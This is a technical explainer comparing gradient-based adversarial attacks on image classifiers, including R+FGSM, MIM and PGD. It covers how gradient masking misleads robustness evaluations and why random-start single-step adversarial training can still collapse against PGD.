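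Loss B has a dip only 0.2 wide, and some runs can step across it. A run succeeds if it starts above 0.55, an interval of length 0.45. It also succeeds if it lands between 0.30 and 0.35 on the way up, since the next step then takes it past 0.55. Six intervals of starting points, each 0.05 long, lead there. The successful starting points therefore have a total length of 0.45 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.75, and the probability of success is 0.75/2 = 0.375.

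A single PGD run fails with probability 0.575 on loss A and 0.625 on loss B, but at least one of ten independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.575¹⁰ ≈ 99.6% on A and 1 − 0.625¹⁰ ≈ 99.1% on B.

PGD's larger step doesn't explain why it succeeded where I-FGSM and MIM failed. With steps of 0.25, those two attacks have the same outcomes as before, with I-FGSM failing on both losses and MIM failing on A. The step size does affect how often PGD succeeds on B. If PGD took steps of 0.1, no run could cross the dip. A single run would then succeed with probability 0.225, and at least one of ten runs would succeed with probability about 0.92.

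Restarts help only if some starting points lead to success. Ten draws of R+FGSM would break A with probability 99.9% and need ten gradients, compared with 100 for ten runs of PGD. On B, every draw with α = 0.5 would fail, but half would succeed with α = 0.3 or 0.6, so a tester who repeats R+FGSM should also vary α.

These probabilities don't measure how often the attacks succeed on real images. The losses were designed to make the attacks give different results, and a real image has thousands of coordinates whose effects depend on each other.

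### Restarts on a real network

The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds on an image is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where p is the chance for one run. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results show that p must vary enormously between images. One 40-step run gave their PGD-trained network an error rate of 6.8%. If every image had p = 0.068, twenty runs would have broken about 76% of the images. The actual error rate after twenty runs was 9.6%.

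Most images must therefore have a p close to 0 or close to 1, and restarts help on the few in between. For an image with p = 0.05, twenty runs raise the chance of success to 64%. Images like this made up only a few per cent of the test set, but twenty restarts still raised the error rate by 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for lengthening a single run from 40 to 100 steps.

Changing the attack's goal or loss made less difference on this network. With 40 steps and one run, accuracy was 93.2% under ordinary PGD, 92.7% under a targeted version, and 94.0% under a version using Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on the gap between the label scores.

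### White-box results on defended networks

Iterative attacks can differ more on defended networks than on undefended ones. Mądry and colleagues ran FGSM, R+FGSM and PGD on two sizes of CIFAR-10 network, a standard ResNet and one ten times wider. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) compares FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on other CIFAR-10 networks. One of these uses the paper's defense, BPFC, which trains a network to compute consistent features across an image's bit planes (the layers formed by the binary digits of its pixel values).

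The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8. The iterative attacks take steps of 2, and neither study lists restarts for them. The first four rows come from Mądry and colleagues and the last four from the bit-plane paper.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | R+FGSM | I-FGSM, 7 steps | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
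| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | – | 47.1 | 43.7 | – |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | – | 50.0 | 45.8 | – |
| FGSM | 92.9 | 96.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single-step with a regulariser | 82.3 | 55.0 | – | 50.9 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| PGD | 82.7 | 54.6 | – | 51.2 | 50.4 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| BPFC | 82.4 | 50.1 | – | 44.1 | 41.7 | 35.7 | 34.4 |

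R+FGSM was 4.2 points weaker than FGSM on both PGD-trained networks. The linear calculation for R+FGSM predicts this for a smooth loss, where the random step wastes budget. On undefended versions of the same two networks, R+FGSM was stronger by 7.9 and 7.6 points. R+FGSM can therefore be stronger or weaker than FGSM, depending on how the network was trained.

The results for the FGSM-trained networks are more surprising. R+FGSM lowered their accuracy by half a point at most, while seven steps of PGD lowered it to zero. On Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet networks, by contrast, adding a random step exposed much of the weakness that single-step training hid. Label leaking may explain the difference. Mądry and colleagues say that their FGSM-trained networks suffer from it, and accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Tramèr and colleagues chose their training attacks to avoid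 it. R+FGSM still uses the true label and moves about half the coordinates exactly as FGSM would, so a network may be able to infer the label from its changes too.

When both attacks took seven steps, PGD's random start lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points compared with I-FGSM on the three adversarially trained networks in the bit-plane paper, and by 2.4 points on BPFC. The effect is small, but seven steps put PGD at a slight disadvantage because a coordinate that starts at one edge of the box needs eight steps of 2 to reach the other. I-FGSM starts in the middle and needs four steps to reach either edge.

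Going from 7 to 20 steps of PGD had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 3.0 to 4.2 points on the PGD-trained networks and by 6.0 points on BPFC. The next 980 steps lowered it by another 1.3 points on BPFC and by at most 0.4 on the others. For networks like these, a tester using seven steps would do better to add steps before worrying about the start, and would gain little from going far beyond 20. On the invented losses, the start matters more than extra steps because every run gets stuck in a dip within a few steps. A tester can't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to increase both steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

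### Where does MIM fit in?

Neither of these comparisons includes MIM. *F²AT* (2023), which proposes a form of adversarial training, runs MIM as a white-box attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks, alongside PGD with 20 and 100 steps. It groups all three as weak attacks and AutoAttack as a stronger one. This rough grouping fits the fact that momentum can't improve on the current gradient where the loss is close to linear.

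Dong, Fu and colleagues ran a fairer test of momentum in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. They gave I-FGSM and MIM the same step size, 0.15ε, and the same 20 steps in white-box attacks on eight CIFAR-10 networks, most of them defended, so any difference between the two attacks must come from momentum. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and the number of steps, but small differences are hard to read from the curves.

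They also warn that DeepSec, an earlier comparison platform, tested defenses with adversarial examples made on undefended models, so its figures are transfer results, not white-box results.

*AttackBench* (2024) provides indirect evidence from a much larger comparison of gradient-based attacks. I-FGSM is among its top-ranked attacks, while momentum and the Adam optimiser appear only occasionally among the best performers. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. This suggests adjusting the step size during the run matters more for white-box strength than accumulating past gradients, though the ranking includes attacks for several kinds of budget and doesn't isolate either feature. Strong attacks can still use momentum. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, uses it and is one of the few attacks that do consistently well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, according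 to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises AttackBench's results for 102 attacks.

### One name, several attacks

The Torchattacks library implements R+FGSM as a multi-step attack called RFGSM, which takes ten gradient steps by default according to the documentation. The step size is unclear because the library's technical report, *Torchattacks*, uses ε − α, but the documentation describes α itself as the step size.

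On the invented losses, the default α of 2/255 with ε = 8/255 corresponds to α = 0.25. The three possible attacks then succeed on these shares of their random draws:

| Version, all with α = 0.25 | Gradients | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues: one step of ε − α | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten steps of ε − α | 10 | all | 1/2 |
| Ten steps of α | 10 | 1/2 | none |

Ten steps can thus make the attack stronger or weaker than the original, depending on their size. On a real network that resists only single-step attacks, either ten-step version may succeed where the original R+FGSM would fail. A paper that reports the result as R+FGSM would then mislead readers about what an attack can do with a single gradient. Other libraries stay closer to the original. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack* (Villalba, 2020) requires α to be smaller than ε and has no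 setting for the number of steps.

Some implementations of PGD also omit the random start. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* (2019), the ProjectedGradientDescent class begins at the original image, so for an L∞ budget it is I-FGSM. It would fail on loss A no matter how many times a tester repeated it. Torchattacks uses a random start for PGD by default, but an example in its technical report switches it off. Its PGD also has no setting for restarts, so a tester has to write the loop that repeats the attack and keeps every success. The library's UPGD, short for "Ultimate PGD", has momentum on and the random start off by default, so it is closer to MIM than to PGD unless the user changes those settings.

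MIM varies in its step size and in how it normalises the gradients:

| Version of MIM | Step size | Steps | Total distance | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | ε/10 | 10 | ε | L1 |
| Torchattacks, default | ε/4 | 10 | 2.5ε | L1 |
| MindSpore, default | ε/3 | 5 | 1.7ε | L∞ |
| Dong, Fu and colleagues, white-box | 0.15ε | 20 | 3ε | L1 |

Torchattacks' default step size is 2/255 regardless of the budget, so the ratio in the table holds only for its default ε of 8/255. If a user lowers the number of steps to three without changing the step size, the perturbation can't exceed 6/255, even though the budget is 8/255.

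With the L∞ norm, MindSpore divides each gradient by its largest absolute entry instead of the sum of its absolute entries. Like the L2 norm, this gives less weight to concentrated gradients, and it can reverse the direction in which a coordinate moves. Suppose the first two gradients are (10, 3, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 2, 2), and μ = 1. With the L1 norm, the second entry of the accumulated sum is 3/13 − 1/7, or about +0.09, so that coordinate moves up. With the L∞ norm, the entry is 3/10 − 1/2 = −0.2, so the coordinate moves down.

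Papers can also use the same name for different attacks. Mądry and colleagues use FGSMᵏ, meaning FGSM repeated k times, as another name for PGD. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses it in an appendix for the basic iterative attack in the Foolbox library. A reader who sees only "FGSM²⁰" in a table can't tell whether the attack used a random start.

AttackBench found that such differences affect results across many attacks. Versions from the libraries AdvLib and Foolbox or the original authors often ranked near the top, while those from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust did so less consistently. It also found coding errors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* therefore urges testers to audit an implementation before relying on it, since small differences can greatly change how robust a model appears.

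The invented losses can be used to check an attack's implementation, because a tester can easily build a tiny two-label network whose loss rises and dips in the same places. With the settings used here, PGD should break loss A in about four runs out of ten. If ten runs all fail, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time, the random start is probably missing.

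## What do gaps between attacks reveal about gradient masking?

When two correctly coded attacks give different results on the same model, the difference is evidence about the shape of the model's loss. R+FGSM can escape a misleading gradient at the original image, MIM can keep moving through a short dip in the loss, and a transfer attack doesn't use the target's gradients. Which attacks succeed therefore gives some indication of what is wrong with the gradients, but the evidence is often ambiguous because too few steps or a bad step size can produce the same pattern.

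### How defenses make gradients useless

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it. They describe three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, a defense for CIFAR-10, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. An attack with a budget of 0.031 can move that pixel between 0.629 and 0.691, but its code stays the same throughout, so the derivative is zero. A pixel at 0.69 can cross 0.7 and change its code, but the derivative at 0.69 is also zero and doesn't reflect that change. Rounding errors can also shatter a gradient, even if every operation in the network has a derivative.

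Stochastic gradients come from defenses that behave randomly when they classify an image. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off a random selection of neurons on every run, so a gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often occur in defenses that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image-generating network this way to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Backpropagation through such a chain multiplies many factors, so the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow very large.

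Athalye and colleagues distinguish these designs from masking that a network learns, where the gradient exists but is a misleading guide for an attack. One example is the sharp curvature that single-step training produces near the data.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The five in the table used different datasets and budgets, so the rows aren't comparable.

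| Defense | Kind of gradient | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | single-step test only | 0% |
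| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

One of the other two was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its paper had not proposed as a defense. The other was Defense-GAN, which the new attack fooled on 45% of images. The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

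In the thermometer paper's own results, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples transferred from another adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%, which suggests gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues' new attack lowered it to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

### What each attack would show

The next table shows what the attacks should do in each situation. An asterisk marks a published result on at least one network. The other entries are inferred from the update rules and the invented losses.

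| State of the gradient | FGSM | R+FGSM | White-box MIM | Transferred MIM | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | returns the original image | adds random noise | stays put or divides zero by zero | can succeed | makes random guesses |
| Random | weaker* | weaker | weaker, but averages over steps | can succeed | weaker* |
| Tiny, with correct signs | works | works | works | can succeed | works |
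| Misleading at the image | fails* | succeeds on some networks* | should usually succeed | can succeed | succeeds* |
| Misleading in a band farther out | may step over the band | depends on where it lands | may cross the band | can succeed | succeeds from some starts |

If the gradient is exactly zero, accuracy under FGSM equals accuracy on clean images. R+FGSM takes only its random step, and each run of PGD ends where it started, so ten restarts only test ten random points. Momentum doesn't help either, because there is no gradient to accumulate.

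Tiny gradients weaken these attacks much less, because they use only the gradient's signs. If each of 100 repeated runs halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, but a 32-bit number can still store the result, and its sign is unchanged. After 200 runs, the factor is about 10⁶⁰ and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Attacks whose steps are proportional to the gradient weaken much earlier. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested a detection-based defense originally evaluated with this kind of PGD. Accuracy fell from 77% to 1% when they normalised the gradient and doubled the number of steps to 100.

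When the gradient is random, an attack needs to average several gradients. Suppose that a coordinate's average slope is 1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the correct sign with probability 0.58, and an average of 25 gradients has the correct sign with probability 0.84. If the average slope stayed the same from step to step, MIM's sum of gradients at the tenth step, with μ = 1, would have the correct sign with probability 0.74. That is better than I-FGSM's 0.58, but MIM's early steps are almost as unreliable as I-FGSM's because they sum only a few gradients. R+FGSM's random step doesn't reduce the noise, because the attack still computes only one gradient.

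Restarts can mislead when an attack is tested on a randomised network. If the network mislabels an image 10% of the time by chance, there is an 88% probability that at least one of 20 runs will seem to succeed, even if the attack has no effect. To avoid this on two of the randomised defenses, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

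Transferred MIM can succeed in every row because its surrogate may have normal gradients, but it may expose only part of the weakness. When Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defense based on JPEG compression, their best transfer attack, which wasn't MIM, left accuracy at 51%, while an attack that replaced the unusable derivatives with approximations left it at 1%.

### Gaps in networks without a defense

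The same symptoms can appear in undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan's *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies three superficial reasons why attacks such as FGSM, R+FGSM and PGD fail.

When a network is extremely confident, its loss is near zero and rounding errors make the gradient useless. Lee and Chandrakasan avoided this by aiming the attack at the second most likely label, for which the loss is larger. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 9.9% under FGSM and from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD. On another ordinary network, they found that a black-box attack did better than a white-box one, which many readers would take as a sign of a defense that masks gradients.

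Another reason is that common network components switch on and off. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and a max-pooling unit passes on only the largest of several values. The gradient reflects the units that are active at the current image, but a step can change which ones are active. In one network, an FGSM step at ε = 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. Using smooth substitutes for these units when computing the gradient lowered one network's accuracy under FGSM by 10 points, but usually changed accuracy under R+FGSM and PGD by only about a point. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the smaller change to the shorter steps that R+FGSM and PGD take.

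Finally, PGD needs more steps to break some networks. A network trained with an excessive penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy under five steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. Under 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so its apparent advantage came from stopping the attack too early.

These effects can change an experiment's conclusion. In one comparison, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.1 points more robust under PGD, but correcting for the first two problems reduced the difference to 0.4 points. An adversarially trained network was much less affected, and its accuracy under PGD fell only from 65.6% to 64.8%.

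The list of three reasons is probably incomplete. For one MNIST network, an exact calculation gave a robust accuracy of 52.4%. PGD gave 55.0% and the corrected attack gave 54.1%, so the corrected attack still missed some adversarial examples.

### Reading a results table

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
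2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the change doesn't reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A large advantage of R+FGSM over FGSM points to curvature, though it isn't on the list. Using the Step-LL versions of both attacks, Tramèr and colleagues found an advantage of 38 points on the Inception v3 trained with single-step attacks and 10 points on the undefended one. Even with several random starts, Lee and Chandrakasan's R+FGSM was weaker than FGSM on six of eight ordinary networks and at most 1.1 points stronger on the other two. An advantage of well over 10 points would therefore be unusual without masking, though this conclusion rests on a small number of networks.

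R+FGSM can beat FGSM without gradient masking, either because FGSM's full-length step overshoots or because the tester compared the best of many R+FGSM draws with a single FGSM run. The tester can check for both by running FGSM with several step lengths and R+FGSM with one draw. If R+FGSM has no advantage, that is little evidence that the defense is robust, because Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks kept over 90% accuracy under both attacks but lost all of it under PGD.

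If a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack may be stuck at a local peak in the loss, have too few steps to reach the edge of the box, or take steps so large that it keeps jumping over the peak. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. If the loss doesn't mostly move in the attacker's favour, a smaller step may help. Doubling the number of steps shows whether the attack had converged.

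A coding choice can produce the same gap. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD versions in four widely used libraries returned the last point of a run, even when only an earlier point had fooled the network. In the original test of a defense based on random image transformations, this hid successful attacks on 33% of the images. FGSM can't lose a success this way because it produces only one point.

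When transfer beats a white-box attack, the significance depends on which white-box attack the tester ran. On the single-step-trained Inception v3, transferred examples caused more errors than white-box Step-LL but far fewer than a 20-step white-box attack. Transfer had exposed a problem with the single-step test, and an iterative attack was enough to overcome it. If transfer beats a long PGD run with restarts, the problem is more serious. The main innocent explanation is near-zero loss, which the tester can check for by changing the target label.

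Averages can hide this sign, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack breaks 300. The white-box attack succeeds more often, as expected, but if it failed on 150 of the 300 images that the transfer attack broke, it is missing many adversarial examples.

If random sampling succeeds where gradient attacks fail, that is strong evidence of a problem, because random sampling is such a weak search. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights, FGSM shifted the score by 0.92, while the best of 100,000 random sign patterns would typically shift it by only about 0.07. For the same reason, a failed random search is little evidence that a defense is robust.

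A success rate that stops rising with ε may reflect a fixed step size. Ten steps of 2/255 can't move a pixel more than 20/255 from its original value, so a budget of 100/255 gives the same result as one of 20/255. FGSM can also overshoot at large budgets. A plateau in the success rate is therefore better evidence of gradient masking when the attack is iterative and its step size grows with the budget.

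At a very large ε, an attack that still fails must be missing adversarial examples, since the attacker could replace the image entirely. But this doesn't show how much the attack misses at the usual small ε, because it may go wrong only after it has moved far from the original image. Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no limit on ε on ten images for each of six published robust models. The attacks failed on two to five images for five of the models and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not follow up with an attack that lowered the models' accuracy at ε = 8/255.

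### A defense that passes all five checks

Many later papers treated the five signs as a test that a defense could pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. It is a defense called parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. The defense's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

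Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked the networks at ε = 4/255 with five restarts. For the last column, they averaged 25 gradients at each step.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | – |
| With noise | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

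Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robustness. When the attack used averaged gradients, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise, which has no randomness to average out.

The first sign could not have revealed this, because the noise weakened both attacks by about the same amount. Without the noise, PGD lowers accuracy by 10.8 points more than FGSM, and with it, by 10.6 points more. The signs are mostly tests of whether attacks rank in the expected order, and a defense that weakens every attack a little can preserve that order. The second sign has a further weakness here, because Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks fail most often on randomised models.

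Popovic and colleagues took the results of the five checks from the designers' report. Their counterexample would be stronger if they had repeated the checks on their own networks. They recommend adding an attack that averages gradients, but warn that even with it, the checks may miss some cases. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

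For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, the randomness can't be the reason, and the attack probably isn't working. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see when the success rate begins to fall.

### Newer checks

More recent methods examine the attack directly instead of inferring a problem from its results. Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks:

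- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image.
- The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point.
- The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The example fools the surrogate but not the target.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails.

Each check suggests a way to fix the attack. Accuracy under defensive distillation, an early defense that made the network extremely confident, fell from 95% to 1% when the attack avoided the rounding errors by using the label scores directly. Accuracy under a defense that combined several networks fell from 48% to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10.

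Another defense, k-WTA, has an extremely jagged loss. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 9% when Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points, took more steps and returned the best point found. R+FGSM would compute its gradient at just one nearby point, which helps only if the loss is smoother there. That is unlikely if the whole region is jagged.

If none of the six checks raises an alarm, the model may still be vulnerable, because the checks cover only known kinds of failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, their test works as follows:

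1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Sample some points well inside the box around the image and others on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the boundary points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every sampled boundary point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that fails to find one is too weak. Random guessing with about the same number of tries shows whether the planted examples are too easy to find.

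Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses whose original evaluations were too weak, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues used stronger attacks to break the other two. The test works with any attack, so a tester could use it to check R+FGSM or MIM before interpreting a gap between them. If an attack fails the test, its result on the original defense can't be trusted, although the defense might still be robust. An attack that passes can find adversarial examples planted in a modified network, but it may still miss adversarial examples in the original network.

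## Why can a model trained on random-start FGSM still fail against PGD?

R+FGSM exposed weaknesses that FGSM missed in models trained on single-step attacks, so an obvious next step is to train on R+FGSM examples instead. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with their convolutional network A. After 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network correctly labelled over 90% of images attacked with R+FGSM, but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

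The attack used in training is a poor test of robustness because training directly lowers the loss on the inputs that attack produces. As with FGSM training, the network can lower this loss either by becoming robust or by making the attack's gradients misleading, and it can score over 90% against the attack in both cases.

A model trained on R+FGSM examples can still fail against a different attack, even one that takes little compute. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. Plain FGSM lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 57.1%, and 100 steps of PGD lowered it to 28.8%.

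### A wider start and a longer step

Random-start training became popular three years later. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used one gradient per image to compute the attack, as R+FGSM does, but started anywhere in the full box and then took a step longer than the budget:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d, \qquad \delta = \Pi\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_0,y))\big), \qquad \alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon$$

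Here d is the number of coordinates, and Π clips the change to the box. The example image is again (100, 150, 200), with ε = 8 and α = 10. If the random start is (102, 155, 194) and the gradient there has the signs (+1, −1, +1), the step leads to (112, 145, 204), and clipping gives (108, 145, 204). The three coordinates have moved 8, 5 and 4 from the original image, all in the gradient's direction.

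Because the step is longer than the budget, even a coordinate that starts at the edge opposite the gradient's direction ends up 0.25ε past its original value. On average, coordinates end up 0.86ε from their original values in the gradient's direction, compared with 0.5ε for R+FGSM with α = ε/2. On a linear loss, these training examples are therefore much stronger than R+FGSM's.

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

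| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues describe random-start FGSM training as just as effective as PGD training. That is true when the comparison is with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker attack. But when Wong and colleagues ran PGD training themselves, with the same techniques for speeding it up, it scored 4.6 points higher than random-start FGSM training.

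They also used an exact solver, which doesn't depend on any attack, to calculate the worst-case accuracy of small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3. At the smaller budget of ε = 0.1, it was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. So single-step training can produce real robustness, at least in a small network tested at a third of the perturbation budget used in training.

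### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training often works for a while, but then, within an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD falls to about zero while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined this collapse at finer intervals by training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saving its weights every 100 batches (an epoch is about 380). Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. A rerun with more frequent checkpoints showed that the steepest part of the collapse lasted about 75 batches.

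Clean accuracy rises because, once FGSM's changes have become harmless, the network is in effect training on clean images, which is an easier task. Someone who watches only the training loss and the clean accuracy would think the run was going well.

A PGD check during training usually reveals the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy suddenly dropped. This raised the accuracy of plain FGSM training under the full PGD test from 0% to 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early. A check that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86% after the collapse. Each step was 2/255, so the three together could move a coordinate by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255.

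A random start can raise the perturbation budget at which FGSM training collapses, but it doesn't prevent collapse at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start networks had 0% accuracy under PGD. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets, so the problem isn't limited to single-step attacks. In one ImageNet run at 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not.

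### Does the random start add variety or shorten the change?

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. FGSM changes each coordinate by ±ε, and R+FGSM with α = ε/2 also leaves some coordinates unchanged, so a network may become robust only to changes of those sizes. In support, they found that PGD more often made changes between 0 and ε in size to a collapsed network's images than to a healthy network's.

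Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD example to a corner of the box before training on it, which removed the variety from PGD training. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a network doesn't need examples from the interior when the corners come from an iterative attack.

They argue instead that the random start helps by shortening the change, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. For a uniform start, the typical L2 length of the change is

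$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the random-start perturbation has a length of about 7.1√d, compared with 8√d for FGSM. If the shorter length explains the benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do equally well. With early stopping during training, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% for FGSM with a step of 7, 45.6% for the random start, and 36.4% for FGSM with a step of 8.

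Length probably isn't the whole explanation, even on CIFAR-10. By the same formula, random-start training at ε = 9 produces changes with a typical length of 8.0√d and still works, while plain FGSM training stops working somewhere above 6√d.

An MNIST experiment in Wong and colleagues' appendix is harder to reconcile with the length explanation. They combined two kinds of start with two step sizes at ε = 0.3 and trained each version ten times. The lengths in the table are calculated from the update rules, in units of ε√d, without clipping to valid pixel values.

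| Start | Step | Typical length | Robust accuracy, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner at ε/2 (R+FGSM) | ε/2 | 0.71 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Random corner at ε/2 | ε | 0.79 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform in the full box | ε/2 | 0.66 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform in the full box | ε | 0.82 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The version with the longest changes did best. Among versions with similar lengths, though, the uniform start beat the corner start by 38 to 60 points, which fits the variety explanation better. Clipping alters the true lengths somewhat, since most MNIST pixels are black and can only get brighter, but it affects all four versions.

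The two sets of results may be compatible, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that variety is unnecessary when the training attack is strong, which leaves open whether it helps a weak one. The MNIST table also helps in interpreting Tramèr and colleagues' 18.0%, because it shows how widely R+FGSM results vary between runs. With a mean of 34.6% and a standard deviation of 36.1, at least one of the ten runs must have scored above 68% and at least one below 17%. A single training run is therefore a poor guide to the method, whether it succeeds or fails.

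### Newer explanations

Recent work mostly examines what changes inside the network. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to abnormal adversarial examples, training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few appear before the collapse, so they could be a cause of it and not just a symptom.

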